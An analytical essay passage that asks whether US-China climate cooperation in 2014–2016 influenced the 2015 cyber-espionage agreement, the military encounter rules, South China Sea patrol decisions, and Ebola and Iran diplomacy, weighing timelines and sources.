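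The agreement doesn't cover ordinary espionage, and the Americans intended this. Rhodes told reporters that all governments engage in certain activities for national security, and that the American complaint was about trade secrets. China could therefore have stolen the personnel files again without breaking its word. The agreement also doesn't say where commercial spying ends and security spying begins. The China Story, an Australian yearbook on China, pointed out that Beijing defines national security so broadly that spying on many industries could count as either. Navigation technology, for example, which Chinese groups kept looking for, has both military and commercial uses.

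Glaser and Vitello also list a promise by the two countries not to attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The fact sheet doesn't include this promise, and Rhodes had played down talk of such a deal three days earlier.

The agreement provided for no inspections or set penalties. Obama said the question was whether words would be "followed by actions", and he kept the power to impose sanctions. The agreement was more demanding than the climate pledges, because Beijing was giving up something it found useful and Washington had sanctions ready.

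### When the hacking fell

FireEye's study, published in June 2016, is the best public evidence on whether China complied. FireEye reviewed activity since early 2013 by 72 groups it suspected of operating from China or serving the Chinese state. It counted 262 successful break-ins to victims' networks, 182 in the United States and 80 elsewhere. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), recorded intrusions fell by over 90 per cent, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

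The decline in hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought China might have arranged it to avoid bad publicity. The agreement may have helped keep hacking low or push it lower, but neither it nor the Joint Announcement can have started the decline, because both came later. The climate talks were under way by mid-2014, but they were secret, and it's hard to see why PLA hackers would have responded to them.

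FireEye's figures come from its own clients and sensors, and because victims often take months to notice a break-in, the figures probably understate the number of break-ins in the latest months. The study also includes attacks on government bodies, so it doesn't measure violations of the agreement. Thirteen groups broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after September 2015. In several of these cases, FireEye saw the groups collect passwords or set up hidden access but did not see any data leave.

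Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the rival firm CrowdStrike, gave a figure much more favourable to the agreement. He told the Los Angeles Times in April 2017 that Chinese hacks of American companies had dropped by more than 90 per cent in the past year and a half, roughly since the deal. The newspaper printed no counts to support this figure, while FireEye published a month-by-month chart, so FireEye's dating is safer to rely on.

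### Rival explanations

The fall in hacking and the promise of September 2015 may have had different causes. The dates rule out some of the possibilities.

| Possible cause | Date | Early enough to start the fall? | Could it explain the promise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public exposure of Chinese hackers | From February 2013 | Yes | Partly |
| Xi's drive to control the military | From 2013 | Yes | Partly |
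| US indictments | May 2014 | Yes, just | Weakly, since China broke off talks |
| Joint Announcement on climate | November 2014 | No | Possibly |
| US sanctions order and threat | April–September 2015 | No | Yes |

The timing of the indictments best matches the start of the decline in hacking, but Xi had begun trying to control the military earlier. He had been attacking corruption since 2013, and in February 2014 he took charge of a new central body for internet security. Some experts told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted to stop officers from using state hacking to enrich themselves and their cronies. If so, cutting back on commercial theft benefited Xi at home, and he gave up less in September 2015 than it seemed. The largest reorganisation, which put the PLA's cyber forces under a new command, came only on 31 December 2015, so it could have kept hacking down but could not have started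 the decline.

Better concealment probably explains part of the fall. One group replaced its tools in late 2014 after a public report exposed them, and some of the new ones were harder to detect. Another group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups. If concealment were the main explanation, most groups would probably have become harder to detect at about the same time.

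FireEye attributed the decline in Chinese cyberattacks to a mixture of Xi's reforms, public exposure and American pressure. American intelligence officials largely shared its conclusions, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

### Compliance and relapse

Two months after the agreement, the US counterintelligence chief, Bill Evanina, said he had seen "no indication" of a change in China's behaviour. But unnamed officials told the Washington Post that the Chinese military had cut back its commercial theft. By the following summer, opinion was more favourable. Maurer (2016) wrote in *What's Next for the U.S. and China in Cybersecurity* that, by several accounts, China had kept its word. The ministerial dialogue met in December 2015 and was still meeting a year later.

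In April 2017 Silvers called the arrangement "fragile" and warned that China might reconsider if it felt cornered on other issues. Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations thought a quarrel over trade, Taiwan or the South China Sea could bring the hacking back. The two governments reaffirmed the promise that October, four months after President Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In November 2018, after the trade war had begun, a senior National Security Agency official, Rob Joyce, accused China of violating the deal. In December the Justice Department charged two Chinese hackers, alleging that they had worked with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service.

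According to the December indictment, part of the hackers' campaign had started by 2014 and continued into 2018. They had broken into firms that manage other companies' computer networks, which gave them access to those companies' systems. If prosecutors were right, some theft continued throughout the quiet period, and China's civilian spies were doing work that the public associated with the PLA. The Trump administration had a motive to publicise violations during a trade war, but the charges were detailed, and they fit the view that China had reorganised its hacking more than abandoned it.

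The cyber promise held for about a year after presidential climate cooperation ended, so it didn't depend on that cooperation continuing. Its later failure is at least consistent with Segal's fear that conflict over trade would spill over and undermine it.

### Whether climate helped

Rhodes provides the best evidence that climate cooperation contributed to the cyber agreement. In the same call with reporters, he said that Obama and Xi's most constructive meetings had been their private dinners, at Sunnylands in 2013 and in Beijing in 2014, where they talked for hours without a formal agenda. He traced the climate deal to those conversations and planned another dinner for the state visit. Perhaps the two presidents learned from the climate deal that their private talks could produce results, and this made Xi readier to believe that a promise on hacking would settle the matter.

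But Rhodes traces the climate deal to the dinners and doesn't claim that the deal led to the agreement on hacking. Obama had been raising hacking with Xi since Sunnylands, and two long dinners hadn't settled it. Meng and the Americans had agreed on a framework before the third dinner.

A second argument is that climate made the visit more valuable, and so gave Xi more to lose. Suppose that refusing to deal on hacking would bring sanctions and a spoiled visit with probability *q*. Let *s* be the damage from the sanctions, *v* the value of a successful visit, and *c* the cost to Beijing of making the promise. Beijing should then agree if

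*q*(*s* + *v*) ≥ *c*.

With invented values of 0.6 for *q*, 8 for *s*, 4 for *v* and 6 for *c*, the left side is 7.2, above *c*, so Beijing agrees. If the climate statement accounted for a quarter of the visit's value, removing it would lower the left side to 6.6, and Beijing would still agree. Climate would be decisive only if it made up more than half the visit's value. That seems unlikely, because this was Xi's first state visit to the United States, with a 21-gun salute and a state dinner. If there is no threat, *q* is zero and climate adds nothing. Climate's contribution would still count as spillover, but it would work by strengthening the American threat, not by building trust.

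Participants' accounts suggest that China agreed because of pressure. Two former US officials who took part in the talks told the Los Angeles Times that China gave in because it feared sanctions would taint Xi's visit. Another American official told the Washington Post at the time that China's goal was "clearly" to keep the issue from disrupting the visit. American officials have an interest in believing that their toughness worked, but Beijing Review, a Chinese state magazine, also treated the threat as serious. It wrote that the talk of sanctions had raised the threat level to perhaps its highest point in the history of the relationship.

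Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, gave a softer account to The Cipher Brief, a security news site. He cited the deal as an example of finding common ground with a rival, but the common ground he described was on hacking, and he didn't mention climate.

Climate officials seem to have had no part in the talks. Meng's delegation came from the security services, the justice ministry and the internet regulator, and the Americans he met were mainly from Homeland Security, the FBI and the White House. Kerry met him too, but as Secretary of State he would have done so regardless of his climate work. At the news conference, Obama discussed hacking and then climate, and drew no connection between them.

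The sanctions threat is therefore the best explanation for the promise, and Xi's wish for a smooth visit explains why the threat worked when it did. Climate cooperation may have given him a little more to protect. Washington indicted Chinese officers for hacking in the middle of the secret climate talks and threatened sanctions three months before the Paris conference, so its conduct on hacking does not fit the critics' charge that it softened other disputes to protect its climate work. It did hold the sanctions back, and Fortune (2015) cites a report that officials wanted to avoid "casting a shadow over Xi's visit", but by then Meng had come to Washington with an offer.

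At the Paris climate conference on 30 November 2015, Obama used his meeting with Xi to stress "full adherence" to the cyber commitments, according to the White House's *Readout of the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). The first ministerial dialogue on cybercrime opened in Washington the next day.

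## Military safety rules and the South China Sea

The safety agreements that the two militaries reached in 2014 and 2015 were easier to make than the promise on hacking, which required Xi to give up something useful, because neither government wanted an accident. In 2001 a Chinese fighter had collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot and forcing the Americans to land on the island of Hainan. In August 2014 another Chinese fighter came within 30 feet of a US Navy P-8 patrol aircraft. Three months later the two defence ministries signed their first safety memoranda. The memoranda did not address the dispute over who controls the South China Sea, which kept bringing the two forces into contact and got worse while climate cooperation was at its best.

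### What the rules require

The ministries signed two memoranda in time for the November 2014 summit. Neither is binding, as Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that week.

In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding on Notification of Major Military Activities* (2014), the US and Chinese defence ministries agreed to brief each other on new defence strategies, white papers and important speeches, and to invite each other's officers to watch exercises. Despite the title, neither country has to warn the other before a large exercise. The host should send its invitation at least eight weeks ahead, and the guest may decline. Officers of about colonel's rank review the arrangement once a year, and either country can leave it by giving written notice. The memorandum doesn't cover missile launches, although China had made an agreement with Russia about those in 2009.

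The second memorandum deals with what ships and aircraft should do when they meet. Its first version covered only ships, and it drew on older rules such as the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a set of signals and safety procedures that Pacific navies had adopted earlier in 2014. The rules for aircraft came in a supplement, the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2015), which officials signed in Beijing on 15 September and in Washington on 18 September, a week before Xi's state visit. Glaser (2015), in *Obama-Xi summit produces landmark deal to reduce dangerous military encounters*, summarised the main points:

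- Pilots should identify themselves, announce their manoeuvres and speak English on an agreed radio frequency.
- The intercepting aircraft should keep a safe distance, and the other should avoid reckless manoeuvres.
- Neither should close in at an uncontrolled speed, hem the other in or use a laser that could injure the crew.
- Crews should refrain from rude language and gestures.

The negotiators did not define a safe distance. They also asked pilots to follow the rules only "to the extent practicable when compatible with mission requirements", a phrase highlighted in The Diplomat's *US-China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015). A pilot sent to drive off a surveillance plane could argue that staying well clear of it was incompatible with his mission. Glaser noted that the rules also lack a provision for emergency landings, one of which caused a diplomatic crisis in 2001.

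Another annex from September 2015, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, covers the telephone link that the two defence ministries set up in 2008. Normally the side that wants to talk gives 48 hours' notice, and the other replies within 24 hours. In a crisis either side can ask for a call without notice, and another officer can stand in if the intended one isn't available. But the procedure is voluntary, and either side can decline a call.

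### Where the rules came from

The preamble to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) traces the rules to a discussion between Obama and Xi in June 2013. The presidents met that month at the Sunnylands summit, where they also agreed on refrigerants. The State Department's *U.S.-China Strategic and Economic Dialogue Outcomes of the Strategic Track* (2014) shows that by July 2014 the two governments had committed to finishing both military measures "as soon as possible". The climate talks were still secret then, and the Joint Announcement came four months later.

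The near miss that August "energized" the US government to get results before the November summit, according to The National Interest's *MOUs*. Glaser gives much of the credit to Xi, who in her view had recognised that an accident could damage the whole relationship. Zhou (2015), a Chinese military scholar, suggested another motive. *A Good Beginning, But Only Halfway Done* called the memoranda the first confidence-building measures between the two militaries, and valued them partly because they put the weaker Chinese forces on a roughly equal footing with the Americans.

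None of these accounts gives climate cooperation as a cause of the rules, and no climate official is known to have taken part. Work on refrigerants and on military safety came out of the same summit, so the most likely link is that both came from the two presidents' wish to steady the relationship. Climate goodwill also did not spread to military cooperation on climate, which Hauger, Xue and Cao (2025), in *Can Rivals Cooperate?*, judged had remained underdeveloped, partly because the PLA had usually regarded climate as a matter of economic development. Climate-related disasters would have been an easy subject for the two militaries to take up, because armies help after floods and storms.

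The two ministries finished the air rules despite a deliberately unfriendly meeting. In June 2015 General Fan Changlong, one of China's most senior officers, visited the Pentagon just after the theft of the American personnel files became public. Ash Carter, the Secretary of Defense, recalled in the Belfer Center's *Reflections on American Grand Strategy in Asia* that he was furious. He confronted Fan about the theft, the South China Sea and North Korea, and refused to endorse a "new model" of military relations. Seven months earlier, his department had signed the notification memorandum, which used that phrase in its first line. The ministries still signed both annexes by the end of September. Since officials could finish the rules in that atmosphere, they probably didn't need help from the climate talks.

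Cooperation spread to some extent within military affairs. The two countries had set up regular talks on safety at sea in 1998, but the talks had achieved little. Glaser reported that the 2014 memorandum revived them because officers now had agreed rules for judging incidents.

### Whether close encounters fell

Glaser counted at least five unsafe Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in 2014 and reported that they became less frequent over the following year. This decline is weak evidence that the agreements worked, because the memorandum of November 2014 applied only to ships and the air rules came after the decline. Chinese commanders may have told their pilots to be more careful after the August near miss, or because negotiations were under way. On 15 September 2015, the day of the signing in Beijing, a Chinese fighter still came within 500 feet of an American reconnaissance plane.

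There were also too few incidents to prove much. If they happened at random and averaged five a year, about one year in eight would have two or fewer even with no change in behaviour.

The evidence is a little better at sea, where the two navies had practised the code together several times. The U.S. Pacific Fleet said the destroyer USS Lassen used it with three Chinese frigates during a four-week patrol of the South China Sea. The two air forces had no plans to practise their rules.

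Military contacts also proved fairly durable. Beijing suspended military exchanges over a US arms sale to Taiwan in 2010, but not over the one Washington approved in December 2015, according to Pacific Forum (2016). In August 2017, after presidential climate cooperation had ended, senior officers signed another agreement on communication. But Beijing canceled several of the military talks in 2022.

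### Islands, patrols and a tribunal

China, Taiwan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Malaysia and Brunei have overlapping claims in the South China Sea. Chinese maps mark Beijing's claim with nine dashes around nearly all of the sea. In late 2013 Chinese dredgers began piling sand onto reefs in the Spratly Islands, in the south of the sea. By 2015, according to the Philippine journalist Ellen Tordesillas, China had created about 2,900 acres (nearly 12 square kilometres) of new land. Several of the new islands had room for a military runway.

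On 25 September 2015, Xi said beside Obama at the White House that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratlys. According to Pacific Forum, some Chinese analysts privately thought he had conceded too much. But Xi stated only an intention and did not define militarisation, and the two governments wrote no agreement on it. The promise on hacking, made during the same visit, had a written text and a ministerial dialogue to follow it up.

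A month later the US Navy began freedom of navigation operations near China's new islands. In these operations, a ship or aircraft passes through waters or airspace to show that the United States doesn't accept another country's claim to control them. The United States challenges friends as well as rivals this way, and in the 2015 fiscal year it challenged claims by 22 countries. On 27 October the USS Lassen sailed within 12 nautical miles of five features in the Spratlys, including Subi Reef, where China had built an island. Twelve nautical miles is the usual width of a country's territorial sea.

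The Lassen's operation sent an unclear message. Under international law, a reef that is naturally under water at high tide has no territorial sea of its own, even if sand is piled on top, so a warship could have exercised freely around Subi. But Subi lies close to another feature that might extend a claim over it. Government lawyers therefore had the ship follow the rules of "innocent passage", the quick and peaceful transit that any ship may make through another country's territorial waters. Some observers thought this implied that the waters were Chinese. Carter did not explain the operation clearly until 22 December, in a letter to Senator John McCain, chairman of the Armed Services Committee (USNI News, *SecDef Carter Clarifies South China Sea Freedom of Navigation Operation*, 2016).

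A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to the first patrol by warning that China might have to build faster if the United States kept "stirring things up", according to Cooper and Perlez in *White House Moves to Reassure Allies With South China Sea Patrol*. The US Navy made a second patrol in January 2016, in the Paracel Islands further north. In February Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told Congress that China was "clearly militarizing" the sea. He pointed to anti-aircraft missiles in the Paracels, which Xi's remark hadn't covered, and to new radars and runways in the Spratlys, which were harder to reconcile with it.

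Two more disputes broke out within days of each other that summer. On 8 July the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, in South Korea. They said it was for defence against North Korea. Beijing objected that the system's radar could see deep into China and might weaken China's nuclear deterrent. China directed its economic pressure at South Korea. Carter later complained that American economists had no answer to a country that would threaten to stop buying South Korean farm goods over missile defences.

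On 12 July a tribunal in The Hague ruled, in a case brought by the Philippines, that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights within the nine-dash line. It also held that building on a reef doesn't give a country rights to the surrounding waters. China had refused to take part in the case, and it kept its islands after the ruling. The Pacific Council's *Ash Carter* noted that Chinese officials called the decision invalid.

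### Joining Paris during the quarrel

China and the United States formally joined the Paris Agreement together on 3 September 2016, 53 days after the tribunal's ruling on the South China Sea. At the same meeting in Hangzhou, Obama pressed Xi to respect the maritime treaty behind the ruling, according to gCaptain, and Xi repeated his objections to THAAD. At the start of the visit, a Chinese official had scuffled with Susan Rice, the US national security adviser, at the airport.

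The climate ceremony is a good example of compartmentalisation. Neither government made it depend on the disputes over the islands or the missiles, and neither dispute disrupted it. This was consistent with Kerry's promise in 2014 that differences would not prevent cooperation elsewhere.

It was, however, an easy test. The two governments had announced in March that they would sign the agreement, and each had chosen its own target. Xi was hosting the G20 and wanted a successful summit, while Obama wanted the agreement in force before he left office. Beijing would have spoiled its own summit if it had stayed out to punish Washington. A project that required a painful concession from one side that September might not have fared as well.

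Disputes at sea did not stop climate cooperation, but after almost two years of successful climate diplomacy, Obama had no visible extra influence over Chinese conduct at sea. In the Los Angeles Times' *Obama makes progress on climate change* (2016), Arthur Kroeber, an economic analyst in Beijing, gave one reason: Chinese leaders felt much less need of anything from the United States, so Washington had less leverage. Relations at sea might have been even worse without the climate partnership, but none of the officials involved is on record as saying so.

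### The patrols that the White House delayed

Critics of the administration said it had gone easy on China at sea to protect cooperation on other subjects, a more serious charge than failing to turn climate goodwill into influence. If they were right, and if climate was one of those subjects, the partnership helped weaken the US response to China at sea.

The White House's delay of patrols is well documented. *As Obama weighed patrol to counter China, Pentagon urged faster action* (Shalal, Spetalnick and Brunnstrom, 2015) reports that the Pentagon was considering them by mid-May 2015. A defence official told Reuters that the military then met "repeated stalling" from the White House and the State Department. On 17 September David Shear, a senior Pentagon official, admitted to the Senate that no US Navy ship had been within 12 miles of a Chinese-built island since 2012. The Washington Free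 Beacon's *Obama Blocks Navy from Sailing Near Disputed Chinese islands* reported that McCain called this "a dangerous mistake" that amounted to recognising China's claims. Randy Forbes, a Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, led 29 members of Congress in a letter asking Obama to lift the restrictions.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Obama had decided to delay a patrol until after Xi's state visit. An official gave Reuters another reason for the delay, saying that a patrol soon after the theft of the personnel files might have looked like a response to it and undermined the argument that the navy was simply exercising a legal right. Reuters added that pressure for a patrol was growing as major powers neared a nuclear deal with Iran, but it quoted no official who gave this as a reason for the delay.

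The caution continued after the Lassen's patrol. The Financial Times reported that the White House did not approve a more provocative option, a pass near Mischief Reef. American officials had spoken of about two patrols a quarter, but by April 2016 the navy had made only two in six months. Naval commanders had hoped for one in December, but officials told The Japan Times (2015) that the administration was reluctant to raise tensions with Beijing while the United States was fighting Islamic State. The administration cancelled another patrol in April. The reasons aren't fully known, but The Diplomat's *The US Cancelled a Scheduled FONOP in the South China Sea* (2016) suggests that the administration probably wanted to limit the diplomatic damage, and notes that American aircraft instead patrolled near Scarborough Shoal, a reef off the Philippines.

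### What commanders could say in public

In April 2016 the Navy Times article *4-star admiral wants to confront China* reported, citing two unnamed defence officials, that Rice had imposed a "gag order" on military leaders. One official said the notes of a National Security Council meeting on 18 March included her request to avoid public comment on China's recent actions in the South China Sea. Xi was coming to Washington for a nuclear security summit at the end of the month, and Rice wanted to give the two presidents "maximum political maneuvering space". The other official said the request had a chilling effect that lasted beyond the summit.

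Jerry Hendrix, a retired navy captain at a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the administration wanted to leave office with "a minimum of fuss and a maximum of cooperation with China". McCain said the administration's aversion to risk had failed to deter China and had alarmed American allies.

The administration disputed the term "gag order" more than the facts. A senior official told CNN (2016) that there had never been one, only an effort to keep departments' messages consistent. CNN's Pentagon sources agreed that the White House had issued no formal order, but confirmed that it was discouraging commanders from speaking publicly, particularly before Xi's visit. Harris said in a statement that any suggestion of a disconnect between his command and the White House was "simply not true", and that he kept his advice to the president private. The Washington Free Beacon's *Obama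 Admin Imposed Gag Order on Officials* reported that Peter Cook, the Pentagon's press secretary, also denied that there was a gag order.

A second report, Navy Times' *White House tells the Pentagon to quit talking about competition with China*, followed in September. It cited four officials who described a classified National Security Council directive ordering Pentagon leaders to stop using the phrase "great power competition". Bryan McGrath, a retired destroyer captain, complained that such "lawyerly nuancing" kept Americans from understanding the problem. An administration official replied that the phrase oversimplified the relationship, and cited progress on climate and global health as evidence. Bonnie Glaser and Michael O'Hanlon, a security specialist at the Brookings Institution, also thought such slogans unhelpful. The directive was not very effective. When Senator Tom Cotton asked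 at a hearing whether the United States was in great power competition with China, Carter answered, "We are. Absolutely right."

### Whether climate was the reason

The official's defence of the directive is the closest the 2016 reports come to linking restraint with climate. But he cited the climate agreement to show that the phrase was inaccurate, and didn't say that using the phrase would put the agreement at risk. In the April report, the experts who explained the White House's caution mentioned nuclear non-proliferation and trade, but not climate.

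Carter had lost most of these arguments, so he had good reason to blame climate if he thought it was responsible. He wrote in 2018 that the State Department and the White House had told his staff to avoid any conflict with Fan that might disrupt relations, and that Obama's instruction for his trips to Asia was "Don't go banging pots and pans over there". He also listed the climate agreement and a Pacific trade pact as Kerry's priorities for Asia, which suggests that climate gave Kerry less reason to support a tougher line. But Carter attributed Obama's own caution to a distrust of Washington's habit of seeking confrontation, and he blamed legalistic officials for the confusion over the Lassen.

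Ryan Hass, who had been the National Security Council's director for China, addressed the charge in Brookings' *Avoiding the climate canard in US-China relations*, written shortly before Biden took office. He had been present for the decisions on the South China Sea, and he saw no basis for the claim that climate talks had stopped Obama from pushing back harder. He also said that climate negotiators never had authority to trade away other issues. Hass was defending both his old colleagues and the incoming administration's plans for climate talks, so his account isn't conclusive. But it agrees with Carter's on the main point, that Obama didn't want a more forceful policy in the first place. If Obama held back because he thought force would be unwise, his restraint wasn't a concession made for climate cooperation.

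The dates only partly support the critics. Xi's visits in September 2015 and March 2016 both produced climate statements, and the White House was careful before each. But it sent the Lassen past Subi Reef less than five weeks before the Paris conference opened, when a quarrel with China could have done the most damage to the climate talks, and it announced THAAD two months before the Hangzhou ceremony. It turned down the December patrol at about the time the Paris talks ended, and told the Pentagon to drop the phrase "great power competition" after both countries had joined the agreement. An administration whose main aim was to protect climate cooperation would probably have been most cautious before the Paris conference and the Hangzhou ceremony.

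In its early months, the Trump administration had no climate partnership to protect, and its defence secretary had reportedly assured Japan that patrols near the islands would become more frequent. Yet the Pentagon turned down the navy's first requests. The Diplomat's *US Freedom of Navigation Challenges in South China Sea on Hold* (2017) suggested that the Pentagon had wanted a successful summit with Xi that April, and then Chinese help against North Korea. An approaching summit and a need for Beijing's help on another problem are evidently enough to delay patrols, even without a climate deal.

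The Heritage Foundation's *Climate Change, Taiwan and U.S. Foreign Policy*, written when Kerry was Biden's climate envoy, argued that the United States could not secure climate cooperation from China without conceding something elsewhere. But it also predicted that Beijing would give nothing on climate in return for fewer US naval operations, because Beijing thought the United States should not be conducting them in the first place. If so, limiting these operations was a poor way to gain climate cooperation, and officials who understood this had little reason to try.

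It is well established that the Obama administration held back patrols and public criticism to smooth relations with China, especially before summits. Smoother relations helped climate cooperation, among other things, so climate may have been one reason for the restraint. The claim that it was the deciding reason is an inference, and most of the evidence is against it.

The harm done by the restraint, whatever its motive, is also easy to overstate, because patrols assert a right to sail past an island and can't stop anyone from building one. According to Shear, China had nearly finished its islands by the Senate hearing in September 2015. Reuters did report that the months of delay let Beijing harden its position, made the first patrol seem more dramatic than it was, and worried military officials in Japan and the Philippines.

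## Ebola, Iran and North Korea

Epidemics and the spread of nuclear weapons endanger both countries, as climate change does, so goodwill from the climate work should have spread to these problems more easily than to hacking or naval patrols. During the partnership, the United States and China worked together on the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Iran's nuclear programme and sanctions against North Korea. Disease, Iran and North Korea were already on Obama and Hu's list in 2009, so climate cooperation could at most have sped up or deepened this work.

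### Ebola before the Joint Announcement

Health officials in Guinea confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014. The virus killed more than 11,300 people, nearly all of them in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone. China gave Guinea $50,000 in early April and sent larger packages in August, September and October, according to *China's Response to the 2014 Ebola Outbreak in West Africa* (Huang, 2017). In August, China sent 115 disease specialists while Western aid groups were pulling their people out. A 59-member Chinese laboratory team left for Sierra Leone in mid-September.

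Washington wanted much more help from Beijing against Ebola. Gayle Smith, who ran the White House team that coordinated the American response, recounted the effort in *How Foes Can Defeat a Common Enemy*. Susan Rice asked for more Chinese aid in September 2014, while she was in Beijing preparing for Obama's November visit. Later that month Xi approved a larger response. Smith and her colleague Ryan Hass then called on the Chinese ambassador, Cui Tiankai. Smith showed him a graph of projected infections rising sharply and told him that only two countries were big enough to bend the curve. Cui promised to speak to his government.

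By then the Chinese military was already preparing. Its Hospital 302 went on alert in early September, according to The National Interest's *White-Coat Warriors*. At the end of October, a Foreign Ministry official announced that the PLA would build a 100-bed treatment centre in Liberia and send 480 medical staff, Lincoln Daily News reported. A team of 163 left Beijing on 14 November, according to China's National Health Commission's *Army medics join Ebola battle* (2014). This was two days after the Joint Announcement, so the departure date alone might wrongly suggest that the climate deal prompted the deployment.

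The Joint Announcement came too late to have caused the cooperation on Ebola, but the secret climate talks that led to it could have done so. Rice was preparing a summit at which Obama hoped to announce climate targets, so she may well have raised climate and Ebola on the same trip. But Smith wrote that the instruction to approach China did not come out of China policy. Obama wanted to end the epidemic and judged that China could help. Smith mentions Rice, Hass, the ambassador and many disease specialists, but no climate negotiator. Her advice for future epidemics is to keep the disease and the wider relationship on "two separate tracks", much like the compartmentalisation Kerry promised in his speech that November.

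China also had many reasons of its own to help fight Ebola. It was hosting the Youth Olympics in August and the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in November, and one imported case could have disrupted either. Up to 20,000 Chinese citizens were living in the affected countries that summer. Huang adds that Beijing wanted to improve its image in Africa, and that it quickly did more after critics, including Obama, complained that it was giving so little.

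Some people hoped that cooperation on Ebola would improve US–China relations, as others expected climate cooperation to do. In August 2014 China Daily's *Ebola collaboration urged* (2014) quoted one observer who thought joint work on the disease would weaken "the negative narrative about US-China power politics". If so, disease control was another possible source of goodwill that autumn, and officials could discuss it openly while the climate talks were still secret.

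### How closely they worked together

In November 2014 the White House described American and Chinese health workers as "working side-by-side" in West Africa. This was fair in Sierra Leone, where specialists from both countries shared laboratories. In Liberia, US Air Force forklifts unloaded Chinese supplies, and Chinese soldiers trained a Liberian engineering company that later helped the US Army build a treatment centre. Cui was so pleased with a photograph of American troops unloading Chinese mobile laboratories that he framed a copy for his office.

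The two militaries otherwise worked separately. Smith recalled that their officers attended the same planning meetings but did not coordinate on the ground, and Huang found no sign of close medical cooperation between them.

China's contribution to the Ebola response was large by its own standards but much smaller than America's. UN figures for 2014 put China's contribution at $47 million, or 1.3 per cent of the world total, and the United States' at $1.76 billion, or 49 per cent. China's own figure was $123 million by late November. The difference is probably mostly equipment and staff, which the UN figures largely leave out. China's treatment centre opened after the worst of the epidemic in Liberia had passed, and by March 2015 its doctors had confirmed only ten Ebola cases.

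### The Africa Centres for Disease Control

The most lasting joint project to come out of the epidemic was American and Chinese support for a new public health agency, the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC). RAPS noted that African governments had been planning it since 2013. In April 2015 Kerry signed a memorandum with the African Union to help create it. Tom Frieden, the head of the US disease-control agency, said Ebola had confirmed the need for such a body, according to the American Hospital Association (2015).

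During Xi's state visit that September, the White House announced that the two countries planned to work jointly with the African Union to set up the agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* (2015) described the visit as taking place at a time of tension, so warm relations alone do not explain the plan. China signed its own memorandum on 15 June 2016, and diplomats from both countries met African Union officials the same day. The African Union (2016) reported that by then the United States had committed $10 million, China had given $2 million, and the two had jointly trained the agency's first fellows.

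Cooperation did spread here, from one health project to another. The two governments had worked on Ebola in the same countries and drawn the same lesson about African health services, and many of the same officials continued the work. Kerry was the only person involved who had a large role in climate policy, and he signed as Secretary of State. The agency opened in January 2017, and Smith judges that it was vital to Africa's response to COVID-19.

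### What remained when COVID-19 began

Direct health cooperation between the two countries fared worse. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had worked in China for three decades. In March 2019 its office there still had 47 staff, about as many as when Trump became president. By December, when doctors in Wuhan first saw patients with COVID-19, it had 14. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, reports that the programme for detecting new outbreaks went from four Americans and ten Chinese to five Chinese and no Americans, although the largest loss of staff was in HIV work.

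The National Science Foundation also closed its Beijing office in 2018, and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) closed its office in 2019 (Taylor, 2020, *U.S. slashed CDC staff inside China prior to coronavirus outbreak*). Linda Quick, an American who trained Chinese epidemiologists to investigate outbreaks, went home in 2019 after learning that her post would end that September, according to KFF Health News' *Trump Administration Eliminated CDC Position Intended To Detect Disease Outbreaks In China* (2020).

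Part of the reason was money. After the Ebola epidemic, Congress gave the CDC about $600 million to build up outbreak detection around the world, and the money ran out in 2019. In January 2018, months before the main tariffs of the trade war, a senior CDC official told staff that the programme would shrink to ten countries, which did not include China.

Politics mattered as well. An American official told Taylor that the White House had pressed agencies to stop funding programmes in China because it saw the relationship as one-sided. When the US ambassador, Terry Branstad, defended the American presence, an administration official told him to "get with the program". USAID said it had lost access to Chinese officials and that China's model of development did not fit American values. The wider quarrel seems to have spread to these programmes, adding to a budget cut that might have come anyway.

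It is uncertain whether a full CDC office would have helped in Wuhan. Frieden thought it might have given Washington earlier information. Scott McNabb, a former CDC epidemiologist, told Taylor that the problem was Chinese censorship, and it is hard to see how four more Americans in Beijing would have overcome it. The office kept its size for almost two years after Trump announced that the US would leave the Paris Agreement, so it can't have depended much on the climate partnership.

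### Iran

China joined the international talks on Iran's nuclear programme in 2006, as the Arms Control Association's *Official Proposals on the Iranian Nuclear Issue, 2003-2013* records. China was one of the P5+1, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council plus Germany. It voted for four sets of UN sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, after other governments softened some of them to win Chinese and Russian votes. Iran accepted an interim deal in November 2013, a year before the Joint Announcement, and the final agreement followed in July 2015.

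The United States and Iran did most of the bargaining over the nuclear deal, but Garver (2016), in *China and Iran*, argues that China played a significant part in persuading Tehran. From about 2011 Chinese leaders feared that if diplomacy failed, the United States or Israel would attack Iran, endangering China's oil supply and its investment plans for the region. China's purchases of Iranian oil fell by 23 per cent over 2012 and 2013. In more than a dozen high-level exchanges between June 2013 and July 2015, Chinese officials told Iran that refusing a deal would probably mean war and that China would help its economy if it accepted one.

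Izadi and Shodaee, by contrast, found that China maintained and even expanded its economic ties with Iran while Washington was persuading most of Iran's other trading partners to cut back. Both accounts could be right if China bought less oil but sold more goods. Either way, China had strong reasons unrelated to emissions for wanting a settlement.

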